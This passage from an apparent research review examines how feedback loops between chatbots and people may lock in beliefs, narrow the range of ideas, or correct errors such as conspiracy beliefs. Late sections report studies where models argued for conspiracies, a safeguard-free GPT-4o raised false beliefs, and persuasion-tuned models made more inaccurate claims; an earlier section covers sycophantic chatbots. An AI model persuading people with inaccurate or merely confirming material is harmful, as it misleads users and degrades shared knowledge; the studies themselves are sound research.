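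Another preliminary version replaced the agents with simple rules for updating probabilities and kept a language model as the authority. The agents began evenly balanced on whether Barack Obama was a good president and ended up 89% sure that he was. Since the agents had no initial lean to amplify, the bias probably came from the language model. If so, the model acquired the bias in training and the loop spread it.

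Later work gives more reason to be cautious about using language models as stand-ins for people. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, showed them comments from the same Reddit forum, and asked again. Six language models then predicted each person's second answer from their first answer and a personal profile. People often didn't change their minds. The models predicted changes more often than people made them, but the predicted changes were smaller, and most models' predictions drifted towards neutral positions.

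An agent that almost always shifts a little will make a group converge faster than real people would. The drift to neutral is the opposite of what happened in the lock-in simulation, which suggests that requiring an unambiguous stance had a large effect there. Pohl and colleagues did not test GPT-4.1-Nano. They warn that errors build up over many rounds, because each round starts from the previous round's output and the models did badly whenever they started from unrealistic opinions.

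Convergence may also result from how the agents themselves behave. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) studied groups built from a single language model and found that they could follow their own earlier choices into a cascade, even without the model being retrained. Groups that include people may behave differently, and the experiments with human participants discussed later address this question.

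### Real conversations with ChatGPT

Qiu and colleagues studied whether users' messages to ChatGPT became less varied, and whether this happened faster after OpenAI replaced old model versions with new ones. They treat a loss of variety as an early sign of lock-in. Their data came from WildChat, a public collection of 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over a year, gathered from a site that offered access to ChatGPT.

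A language model listed the concepts in each conversation, about 5.4 million in total. The researchers then grouped similar concepts into clusters, and those clusters into larger ones, to form a tree. Their main measure, lineage diversity, is based on the smallest cluster that contains two randomly chosen concepts. If this cluster is usually a large part of the tree, the concepts are mostly unrelated and the score is close to 1. If all the concepts are identical, the score is 0. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion, which the paper calls value-laden.

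The score is very sensitive to exact repetition. In a tree of 5 million concepts, if one random pair in a hundred were identical and all the others unrelated, the score would be about 0.3. A news story that led many people to ask about the same thing could therefore lower it sharply.

To test the effect of new versions, the researchers used a regression kink design. They fitted one curve to the diversity scores before a switch and another to the scores after it, then tested whether the trend changed direction abruptly at the switch. Most other influences, such as a gradual change in who uses the site, should alter the trend smoothly. They also ran a regression on the heaviest 1% of users to see whether the same person's messages became less varied after each switch.

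| Test, for value-laden concepts | Result on the main measure |
|---|---|
| Trend over the year, GPT-4 | Diversity fell |
| Trend over the year, GPT-3.5 | Diversity rose |
| Switch to a new GPT-4 version | Trend turned downwards |
| First switch to a new GPT-3.5 version | Trend turned downwards |
| Second switch to a new GPT-3.5 version | Trend turned downwards |
| Same heavy users after switches | Lower, but not significant (*p* = 0.07) |

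The opposite trends for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are hard to reconcile with a general loss of diversity. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have divided their tasks between the two models, but doubt that this explains such a large gap on value-laden concepts. When they included all concepts, diversity fell for both models.

The evidence from version changes is more consistent, though it weakens under other measures. After the second GPT-3.5 switch, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant fall, and one of the others showed a rise. In the regressions on heavy users, all six estimates were negative, but only two were significant, and both came from secondary measures that ignore most of the tree's structure.

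A new version also differs from the old one in more than its training data. It may write longer answers, refuse different requests or be better at programming, and any of these can change what people ask on the day of the switch. Qiu and colleagues reply that rival companies' launches did not coincide with these dates, and that a rush to try a new version would not produce a lasting change in the same users. These replies address temporary or outside causes, but not a lasting change in what the chatbot is useful for. Qiu and colleagues say they don't yet know why the drops occurred.

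The study also assumes that OpenAI trained each version on more recent human data, without examining that data. Attributing a drop to the whole loop would require knowing that the new version had learned from people whom the old version influenced. Qiu and colleagues point out that companies that run chatbots could test this better by giving randomly chosen users different versions and following them for longer.

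Even a clear fall in diversity would not by itself show lock-in, because the measure records which subjects people bring up, not what they believe about them. People who ask for arguments for the death penalty mention much the same concepts as people who ask for arguments against it, so their beliefs could converge or diverge without changing the measure. It also doesn't show whether those beliefs are true.

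### How trust changes with the size of the group

The threshold for lock-in includes the number of users, but Qiu and colleagues argue in a footnote that this does not make the condition almost trivial to meet for a chatbot with a billion users. They write that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows, and that a poll of 5 million strangers may influence someone less than a talk with five friends.

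Lock-in depends heavily on whether the AI adds up people's claims or averages them. If it gives each of 100 users a weight of 1/100, the total no longer grows with the group and the product is λ₂. Lock-in would then occur only if people trusted the AI's claimed precision more than their own. Language models probably do some of both. Pretraining makes a model more likely to repeat claims that are common in its training data, which resembles adding, but the thousandth copy of a claim probably counts for less than the second. The paper doesn't estimate λ₁ for any real chatbot.

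A rough figure for λ₂ comes from *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models. On average, people gave the AI's information 0.285 of the weight that a perfectly rational person would have. If that figure carried over to an adviser with 100 users, lock-in would require λ₁ to exceed only about 0.035. But if the adviser averaged its users' claims, the product would be 0.285, well below the threshold. So the same level of trust could lead to lock-in or to convergence on the truth, depending on how the AI learns.

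In Kong and colleagues' model, a person who double-counts evidence can become less accurate as the AI becomes more capable, because a stronger AI supplies more evidence to count twice. At a trust level of 0.285, this can happen only if the person already has more than about 86% of the AI's evidence. Low trust therefore gives some protection, but it also means people benefit less from the AI. GPT-4o alone did better than people working with GPT-4o, and the researchers estimate that better-judged trust would have raised the pairs' accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points.

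Trust might also rise as more people use a chatbot, contrary to the footnote. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulated agents who could solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or check it. When agents saw others accept answers unchecked, they checked less themselves, and the whole population could tip into relying too much on the AI. The tipping reversed when agents could see others checking.

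### A second model of the same loop

The closest thing to an independent check on the theorem is an economics paper, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). It also models an AI that trains on beliefs it has helped to shape, but the people in its model average beliefs instead of adding up evidence. Each person starts with one unbiased piece of information. In every round, people adopt a weighted average of their contacts' beliefs and the AI's output, while the AI's output moves towards a weighted average of everyone's beliefs.

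Acemoglu and colleagues' model has no threshold in trust because nobody's claimed certainty can grow. The population always reaches a consensus, which they compare with the average of everyone's original information. The two usually differ even without an AI. If most people belong to one group and listen mainly to each other, that group's information gets too much weight.

Whether an AI makes this better or worse depends partly on how fast it updates. A slow AI can improve the consensus if its developers choose suitable weights for the two groups in its training data. Above a certain speed, practically no choice of weights improves it across all the conditions the researchers consider, which vary in how separate the groups are and how much each relies on the AI. A fast AI learns beliefs that the majority has already distorted, then feeds them back. If the training data favour the majority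 strongly enough, the AI makes the consensus worse at any speed. Separate AIs that each learn about one topic from the people who know it best do better than no AI.

This model supports part of the lock-in argument, because a population in it can settle on an error through the loop without anyone intending it. It does not support the claim that moderate trust makes this inevitable, and it cannot test whether the error would survive new evidence, because nobody in the model receives any after the start.

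### Whether people learn to discount the adviser

People who notice that an adviser is often wrong may stop trusting it. Qiu and colleagues extended their theorem to let trust vary between people and over time. Lock-in still follows if trust changes slowly enough and the sum of λ₁λ₂ over all users always stays above some number greater than 1. The extension covers ups and downs in trust, but not the fall below that threshold that a sceptic would expect.

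Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people lose trust in a model that keeps arguing for wrong answers. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. Some participants had a helpful model that always argued for the right answer, and others had an unhelpful one that always argued for a wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded participants 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the helpful one.

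The questions were deliberately difficult. In a preliminary test people got only 47% of them right, no better than guessing between the two options, so participants had little knowledge of their own to help them recognize a bad adviser. Five conversations are also few compared with years of using a chatbot. Still, the result suggests that discounting works best where the truth comes out quickly, as when a program crashes or a train fails to arrive. It may take decades to learn whether a shrinking population is good for future generations.

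Agreeable chatbots could weaken what feedback there is. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers a user who tells a chatbot their current theory and receives examples chosen to fit it. Even a user who reasons perfectly from those examples becomes more confident but no closer to the truth. The lock-in theorem also allows for a loop of one person and one chatbot, but the threshold then becomes λ₁λ₂ = 1, so lock-in would require at least one of the two to trust the other as much as itself.

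The paper defines lock-in as irreversible, but the formal model allows recovery if trust falls far enough. In the single-variable version, if *ρ* is 1.1 for 50 steps and then 0.9 for another 50, the inflated belief from the first period by then supplies only about 7% of the agent's view, and its complete record of observations supplies the rest. *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by some of the same researchers, also argues that early interventions may reverse the harm. One possible intervention is to train models to track where reports came from, the subject of *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026).

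In this version, an agent can recover from a false belief only if it never stops observing and never forgets. Someone who has relied on a chatbot for every question about vitamins for ten years may have no independent record to return to.

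## The view that the loop narrows ideas without making them falser

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, repeatedly asked two small language models to list twenty languages. They mentioned Italian 508 times and a sign language once, although about 72 million people use sign languages and about 68 million speak Italian. Leaving sign languages out doesn't make a list false, but people who learn from such lists will also leave them out when they write about languages, and the next model will train on text that mentions sign languages even less.

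On this view, the main harm from a belief loop is homogenisation. Fact-checking would not stop it, because there may be nothing false to correct. New evidence might not stop it either, because people who are willing to change their minds about a subject may no longer think of it.

### Why models favour typical answers

Learning to predict text does not alone make a model narrow. If 60% of texts give one answer to a question and 40% give another, a perfect predictor that chose words according to their probabilities would reproduce that split. In practice, though, models reproduce common facts more reliably than rare ones, and many systems discard the least likely words before choosing the next one.

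Post-training narrows the answers further. Suppose 60% of raters like answer A and 40% like answer B. A model that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% pleases 52% of raters on average, while a model that always gives A pleases 60%. Training for approval therefore pushes the model towards always giving A, even though a large minority prefers B.

Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, measured this narrowing in AI answers about climate change. They asked 29 models for the best or most promising solution to climate change, using 64 wordings and repeating each 50 times, and sorted the answers into 48 topics. For eight families of open models, they compared post-trained versions with base versions, which have only been pretrained. The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times higher in the large post-trained models than in the smaller base models. An increase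 of that size would take a topic from 10% of answers to about 83%. Social and political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy all became rarer.

The same thing happened with prompts about poverty and homelessness. Post-trained models suggested a universal basic income more often than base models did, and landlord reform less often. The prompts probably exaggerate the effect because they called for a single solution in one sentence, while a chatbot writing a full page has room for several.

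### How a group can lose variety while its members improve

When many people consult the same few models, each may do better work while the group's work becomes more alike. Peter and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Doshi and Hauser, which found that generative AI made individuals more creative but made their collective output less varied.

Narrowing the range of ideas can make the best idea worse even when the average idea improves. Suppose 100 students each invent a plot for a story, and a teacher marks the plots out of ten. Working alone, they produce 100 different plots with an average mark of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, so the best plot should get about 7.5. With a chatbot's help, the average rises to 5.5 and the standard deviation stays the same, but the chatbot suggests only ten plots, which the students share. The best of those should get about 7.0.

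Each student sees only their own improvement, so none has a reason to stop using the chatbot. The chatbot helps the class if every student needs a decent story, but if the school will publish only the best one, the chatbot does harm unless it raises the average by nearly a full point. Research and invention are often more like the second case, because one very good idea can be worth more than many fairly good ones.

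The loop can then carry the narrower range of ideas back into training. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article about them without its help. Writers who all rely on Google's top results can also write similar articles, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

People can get less typical answers by explaining what they want, though this takes effort. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023) models a loop in which the outcome depends on how the required effort changes over time. In two cases that start with the same required effort, variety recovers in one and collapses in the other, leaving everyone's output identical. In the case that collapses, the required effort stays high until the variety is gone, then begins to fall.

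### Changes across the web

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, looked for signs of narrowing in 33 monthly samples of new web pages, drawn from the Internet Archive and dating from August 2022 to May 2025. They took the longest paragraph from each page and kept only those in English with at least 100 words. A commercial detector, Pangram, classed about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, up from around zero before ChatGPT's launch.

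They then tested whether six features of the pages rose or fell with the share of AI text.

| Feature of the month's pages | Correlation with AI share | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| Share of checked claims that were false | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Links to other pages per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
| Repetitiveness of the text | −0.02 | 0.89 |
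| Similarity of style between pages | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Only the first two results are statistically significant, and both would remain so after a standard correction for running six tests. They fit the view that AI makes the web more uniform without making it less accurate. In the team's survey of US adults, however, most respondents thought that AI was also spreading errors, and 83% thought it was replacing individual writing styles with a generic one.

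These correlations are weak evidence that AI caused the changes. The AI share rose through most of the period, so anything else that rose steadily would correlate with it too, including a shift in what businesses put online or in which sites the Archive copies. The test also treats each month as an independent observation, though neighbouring months are similar. Comparing month-to-month changes would be more convincing.

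Dolezal and colleagues also compared AI pages directly with other pages, which depends less on the time trend. AI pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning, and their average score for positive tone was about twice as high. These differences may overstate AI's effect if people use it more for some kinds of page than for others. Advertisements for holiday flats, for example, are cheerful and similar whoever writes them. The comparison may also understate the effect, because articles like the one about films count as human.

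The similarity scores were 0.070 for AI pages and 0.053 for the rest, on a scale where identical texts score 1, so two randomly chosen pages still had very little in common. Such scores also depend heavily on subject, and texts expressing opposing opinions can score as similar, as in the WildChat study of lock-in.

The finding on factual errors is less reassuring than it looks. A language model picked out up to five claims from each page, and 50 people recruited online checked them against other sources. Each person took claims from five pages, so the result rests on at most 250 pages, or fewer than eight a month. With so few pages, the monthly error rate will vary by chance, which makes a real trend hard to see. Even without that problem, with only 33 monthly values the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.16, which allows for a clear fall in errors or a slight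 rise.

### Changes in writing style

Other researchers did find that style is becoming more uniform. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) measured how much texts differ in complexity. They scored each text on five features, including how varied its vocabulary is, how many words it uses only once, and how far apart grammatically linked words are. They calculated the variance of these scores across each month's texts. The variance is high if some writers are plain and others elaborate.

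The final version, which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, covers more than 880,000 texts. Its main figure comes from an experiment in which GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrote thousands of human texts. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the paper, rewriting reduced the variance in complexity by 21–50%. Variance is a squared quantity, so a typical text moved 11–29% closer to the average.

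The experiment is good evidence that the rewriting caused the drop in variance, since the researchers compared the same texts before and after. But in the 2025 version, GPT-3.5 left the variance of a set of personal essays almost unchanged. Llama 3 increased it for computer-science abstracts when prompted to correct the grammar, though not by a statistically significant amount. All three models are now old, and people who edit with AI may reject some of its changes.

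In 87% of cases, the rewritten text scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning to the original. This supports the idea that models change style but not content, although *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found changes of meaning in AI edits. The rewriting also removed some information about the writers, as programs that predict personal characteristics from text were on average six percentage points less accurate afterward.

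The evidence from published texts is less clear. Sourati and colleagues found that variance declined after ChatGPT's launch in stories on Reddit, in local news on the US site Patch, and in the computer-science abstracts. Variance in the abstracts had been falling since 2018, but it fell faster after the launch. On Patch it dropped abruptly at the launch, which is odd, because few local reporters could have been using ChatGPT in its first weeks. The researchers also tested whether the share of AI text predicted later variance, at delays of one to 20 months. It did so at four delays for the abstracts, at none for Patch, and at one for Reddit, which is about what chance would produce in 20 tests.

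Dolezal and colleagues found no significant change in style, but this does not contradict the rewriting experiment. They measured style by counting how many three-character sequences, such as "the" or "ing", two pages share. Two texts can share many of these and still differ greatly in complexity, so if an editor made both equally complex, the count might hardly change. Their samples also mixed every kind of English web page, most of them still classed as human at the end, whereas the experiment put every text through a model. Finally, their correlation for style was positive, at 0.24, which with 33 months of data is compatible with no relationship or with one as strong as they found for meaning.

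### Models of long-run loss

A fall in variety over three years could level off or continue. Three theoretical models describe conditions under which it would continue until much of human knowledge was lost.

In Peterson's model, knowledge is a bell curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people choose whether to pay full price for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI sample from the middle, or learn nothing. The public's estimate of the curve comes from the latest 100 samples. People earn more if their sample moves this estimate closer to the true curve, and they use earlier rounds to judge which kind of sample is worth buying.

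The result depends heavily on the assumption that AI never supplies anything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the centre, which excludes over 40% of the curve. When AI samples cost the same as samples from the full curve, the public's picture ends up 0.09 from the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance rises to 0.22 when AI samples are 20% cheaper and to 0.40 when they are 50% cheaper. The effect is minimal if AI covers everything within two standard deviations.

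The narrowing gets steadily worse only if new generations also mistake the public's current picture for the whole of knowledge. Otherwise, the tails become thinner and then stabilize. People can also limit the damage if they quickly notice that rare knowledge has become more valuable. However, the model cannot separate variety from accuracy, because it treats the truth as a spread of ideas, which makes a narrower picture automatically less accurate. This assumption is more suitable for questions about what makes a good life than for questions about the boiling point of water.

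*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) is about the effort people put into learning. An investor, for example, needs general knowledge, such as how bonds work, and specific knowledge, such as how much risk they can bear. Studying finance teaches both. People study for their own benefit, but what they learn about bonds also adds to a stock of general knowledge that everyone can use. The key assumption is that AI replaces only the specific knowledge. As AI's personal advice improves, people study less and the common stock shrinks. Studying then becomes less useful, because specific knowledge is of little use to someone who doesn't know how bonds work, so people study even less.

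If *X* is the precision of general knowledge and *E* is everyone's total effort, the stock changes according to

1/*X*ₜ₊₁ = 1/(*X*ₜ + *kE*ₜ) + Σ²

where *k* is how much each unit of effort adds and Σ² is how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete. When *X* is small, the amount lost in each period is proportional to *X*², so people must put in about that much effort to keep the stock from shrinking. The effort they choose is proportional to *X*^(*ε*/2). Here *ε* is the elasticity of effort, or roughly the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%.

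When *ε* is above 4, effort shrinks faster than *X*², so a small stock of general knowledge dwindles to nothing. A society that starts with enough general knowledge can still avoid this collapse, but only until AI's accuracy passes a certain threshold. Beyond that threshold, the stock vanishes whatever its starting level. When *ε* is below 4, the stock settles at a positive level, which is lower the more accurate the AI is.

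An elasticity of 4 is high, since it means people would cut their effort by about a third if the reward fell by a tenth. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, points out that nobody has measured the real figure. But it cites one sign of the process, a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. How much knowledge was lost depends on whether the missing posts would have contained anything new.

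The critique also disputes the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. In an extension to the model, Acemoglu and colleagues find that if AI generates some general knowledge without human help, the stock of knowledge never reaches zero, though more accurate personal advice still lowers it. AI systems can already produce such knowledge in fields where a computer can check the result, such as mathematical proof, but this is harder where checking is slow or expensive.

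Another objection, from Robbins in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, is that each generation in the model consists of identical people who never overlap with the next. Robbins argues that including older people who pass on what they know would change the results on stability. People may also notice when an answer they copied fails. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues of a long-standing puzzle about copying. Copying takes less effort than finding things out, but if too many people copy, too few notice when the world changes, and the population ends up no better off. In the simulations, this still happened when people could copy from an AI, but not when those whose copying had failed could learn for themselves.

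Acemoglu and colleagues' basic model covers only half of the belief loop. It holds the AI's accuracy fixed, so personal advice stays just as good while general knowledge disappears, and human text never affects later models. The 2026 model by Wu and colleagues, which the first section mentioned, includes both halves. Its three variables are human cognition *H*, data quality *Q* and model capability *M*, and *u* is the share of thinking that people hand over to AI:

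*H*′ = *a*(1 − *u*) − *buH* + *r*₁

*Q*′ = *cH* − *dA* + *r*₂

*M*′ = *eQ* − *fS* + *r*₃

The prime marks a rate of change. *A* is the amount of AI content, which grows with *u* and *M*, and *S* is the synthetic noise that comes with it. The *r* terms stand for outside help such as education, data curation and technical innovation, and the other letters are constants. The key assumptions are that handing over more thinking to AI always erodes human cognition, and that more AI content always lowers the quality of the data.

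Wu and colleagues describe three regimes. In "co-evolutionary enhancement", people rely little on AI, and cognition, data quality and model capability all grow. In "fragile equilibrium", reliance is moderate and outside help keeps the system steady. In "degenerative convergence", reliance passes a critical level without enough outside help, so cognition and data quality decline while model capability settles at a level that Wu and colleagues interpret as low in diversity.

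The equations have no true tipping point, because for any fixed *u* above zero they have only one resting point, and it is always stable. With *a* and *b* equal to 1 and no outside help, human cognition settles at (1 − *u*)/*u*, which is 4 when people hand over a fifth of their thinking, 1 when they hand over half, and 0.25 when they hand over four fifths. The decline is steep, but it is neither sudden nor hard to reverse. Wu and colleagues place their critical level where the slope of data quality changes fastest, but a smooth curve without a tipping point can also have such a place. They present the model as conceptual and have not fitted it to data. The model has no variable for variety, so it adds little to the case that variety will collapse.

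### When lost variety does harm

Peter and colleagues accept that homogenisation is not a problem in itself, since post-training also reduces variety when it removes toxic and inaccurate answers. People lose nothing by agreeing on settled facts such as the boiling point of water. The disagreement is about questions that have several good answers, or whose best answer nobody knows yet. On these questions, a society that has kept less popular ideas can switch to them if the favourite fails.

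If models were simply converging on the truth, errors on the web should become rarer as the share of AI text grows. Dolezal and colleagues' correlation is in that direction, but it is too uncertain to show that this is happening. The climate answers give some reason to doubt that models are only becoming more accurate. Post-training made open models mention nuclear energy less, yet the newer commercial models in the same study mentioned it much more often. The case for nuclear power cannot have changed that much between models, so at least part of the convergence reflects how developers trained them. Peter and colleagues also argue that the missing social and political approaches matter in practice, because social changes often cut emissions faster and more cheaply than technology alone.

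AI may also widen the range of ideas a person considers. Someone who would have thought of two solutions to a problem may get five from a chatbot. But if 100 people get the same five, the group may have fewer ideas than before, so evidence that individuals benefit cannot show that the group does. The effect also depends on what people would have done without the chatbot. Peter and colleagues cite a study of 27 models whose answers contained a narrower set of claims than basic web searches did. A chatbot may therefore narrow the view of someone who used to search but broaden the view of someone who never looked anything up. Dolezal and colleagues note that AI can help people who are not fluent in a language take part in public discussion, which could bring in missing views.

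*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a research review, notes that global communication had made language and thought more uniform before chatbots. Some of the decline in variety since 2022 might have happened anyway.

Better prompts restore some variety. When Peter and colleagues told four commercial models to brainstorm very different solutions before answering, the answers became more diverse. The models recommended renewable energy less automatically, but they still hardly ever mentioned alternative economic systems, and they mentioned clean transport less often than before. Making the models' word choice more random is unlikely to be enough, because the narrowing appeared even with a good deal of randomness.

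ClimateGPT, a specialised model trained to answer questions about climate, gave the most varied answers of the post-trained models and came closest to the base models in how often it raised each topic. In a separate theoretical paper on AIs that average people's beliefs, Acemoglu and colleagues found that replacing specialised AIs with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one topic. Switching between general chatbots may help less. Peter and colleagues cite several studies in which models from different companies gave increasingly similar answers.

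## The view that the loop can correct error

A belief loop can spread accurate claims as well as false ones. If a chatbot's answers about vitamins are more accurate than its readers' beliefs, readers who adopt those answers become better informed, and the text they later write contains fewer errors for the next model to learn. People can add information the model lacks, such as the result of a trial that ended last week. Over several rounds, people and models could make each other more accurate.

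The best argument for this view is the breadth of the text that language models are trained on. People hold false beliefs for many reasons, and no human expert knows the evidence against all of them. A model trained on a large share of what people have written can respond to the particular reasons one person gives, at any hour and at very little cost.

### What correction requires

Without evidence from outside the loop, people and models only average their errors. Suppose people overrate a vitamin's benefit by 10 points and a model overrates it by 4. In every round, people move 30% of the way towards the model's estimate, and the next model takes half its estimate from people and half from the previous model. Both end up overrating the benefit by about 7.2 points, which is an improvement for people but not for the model. If each new model instead takes half its estimate from people and half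 from accurate clinical trials, people's error falls to 8.2 points in the first round and by 15% in each later round, which leaves about 1.9 points after ten rounds. Higher uptake then speeds up the correction, and if people move 60% of the way towards the model, their error falls by 30% in each later round.

People also have to trust the model more on topics where it is more accurate. Suppose the model overestimates the wait for a local bus by 10 minutes, and passengers overestimate it by 4. If they trust the model as much about buses as about vitamins, their error grows to 5.8 minutes. Jones and colleagues found that people are much better at discounting a bad adviser when they soon see the right answer.

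An adviser that can tell when people are repeating its own claims won't count them twice, so old evidence doesn't crowd out new evidence.

Finally, two sources can correct each other only where their errors differ. If two estimates are each typically off by 10 points and their errors are unrelated, their average is typically off by about 7. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically off by about 9.5. Homogenisation therefore weakens correction even when it adds no errors, because people who learn from the same chatbot tend to share its mistakes.

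### Conversations about conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a hard test of whether AI can correct people, because many psychologists thought that believers were nearly immune to evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory in three exchanges, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the model about an unrelated topic.

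Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Belief fell by about a fifth from its starting level, compared with 1–3% in the control groups. The fall was 16.8 points larger than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points larger in the second. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended up thinking it more likely false than true, compared with 2% of the control group.

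The effect also lasted. The researchers questioned participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change since the end of the conversation. Even if everyone who dropped out had gone back to their original belief, the effect would still have been about 12.7 points.

The paper's data contained mistakes. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. A corrected version of the dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, appeared in September 2026. With the corrected data, the main analyses include 2,044 people, and belief still falls by about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said he and his students had reproduced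 the results in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

The effect might have occurred because the evidence persuaded people, because they deferred to a machine that seemed neutral, or because they enjoyed a patient, friendly conversation. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these explanations in *Just the Facts* by changing one feature of the conversation at a time.

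| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Model aims to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Model's answers about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants know that the model will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| Model persuades without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed clearly from the standard one. In that version, the model still told people that the theory was false, but it replaced the evidence with many more stories and metaphors. The comparison shows that evidence works much better than storytelling. The experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 6 or 7 points, so it could have missed moderate differences between the other versions.

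A second experiment in the same paper used the newer GPT-5.2 and replaced the conversation with a single message written for each participant. The message had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. People who had little trust in AI still changed their minds considerably. In a separate experiment with 955 people, *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that the conversations worked even when participants thought they were talking to a human.

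This is encouraging for the corrective view because it suggests that people were responding to what the model told them and not to its authority, so a well-informed person might do as well. The method has worked on other subjects too. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a report from the ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism, describes a study in which fact-based conversations produced a lasting fall in such beliefs.

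All these experiments concern uptake. In them, researchers also chose which false beliefs to target and told the model which way to argue, whereas an ordinary user may ask a chatbot to support a theory.

### Persuasion without accuracy

People may be persuaded by things that only look like evidence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers then told a model to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

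A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version was also about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it. Participants were poor at telling the honest model from the dishonest one. In the first experiment, their trust in AI rose more after the model had argued for the theory, but when all four experiments were pooled, trust was slightly higher after it had argued against. Participants who trusted AI more at the start were easier to persuade in either direction.

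When the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate arguments, the increase in belief when it argued for conspiracies dropped to 4.6 points, while the decrease when it argued against them stayed at about 11. The model didn't support the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and it often ended up arguing against the theory once it had begun listing accurate facts. True statements can still mislead, since even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguments for a conspiracy raised belief by about 5 points under this instruction.

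The fourth experiment also provides evidence about return, because participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion willing to share a post opposing it rose by 22. Arguments for the theory had much less effect. With the three models that mostly followed the instruction to promote conspiracies, the proportion willing to share a supportive post rose by 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

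If people behave this way outside experiments, the text that returns to training would favour corrections even where private belief does not. But nobody published these posts, and people may be unusually careful with conspiracy theories because sharing one can be more embarrassing than sharing, for example, an exaggerated claim about a vitamin.

The largest study of AI persuasion gives a reason for concern about how developers train models. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models, which tried to move them towards a chosen position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made.

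The most persuasive conversations contained many checkable claims. When the researchers told models to focus on facts and evidence, opinions moved by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when they just told models to be as persuasive as possible. But the extra claims were less reliable. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

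Training for persuasion also made replies less accurate. Hackenburg and his co-authors trained a second model to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidates. With the open models they tested, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. They also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

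The false claims were probably a side effect of this search for persuasive material, not the reason the material was persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. A model required to be accurate might therefore be almost as persuasive. But a developer who rewards only persuasion, or human approval that depends on it, has no reason to check for errors.

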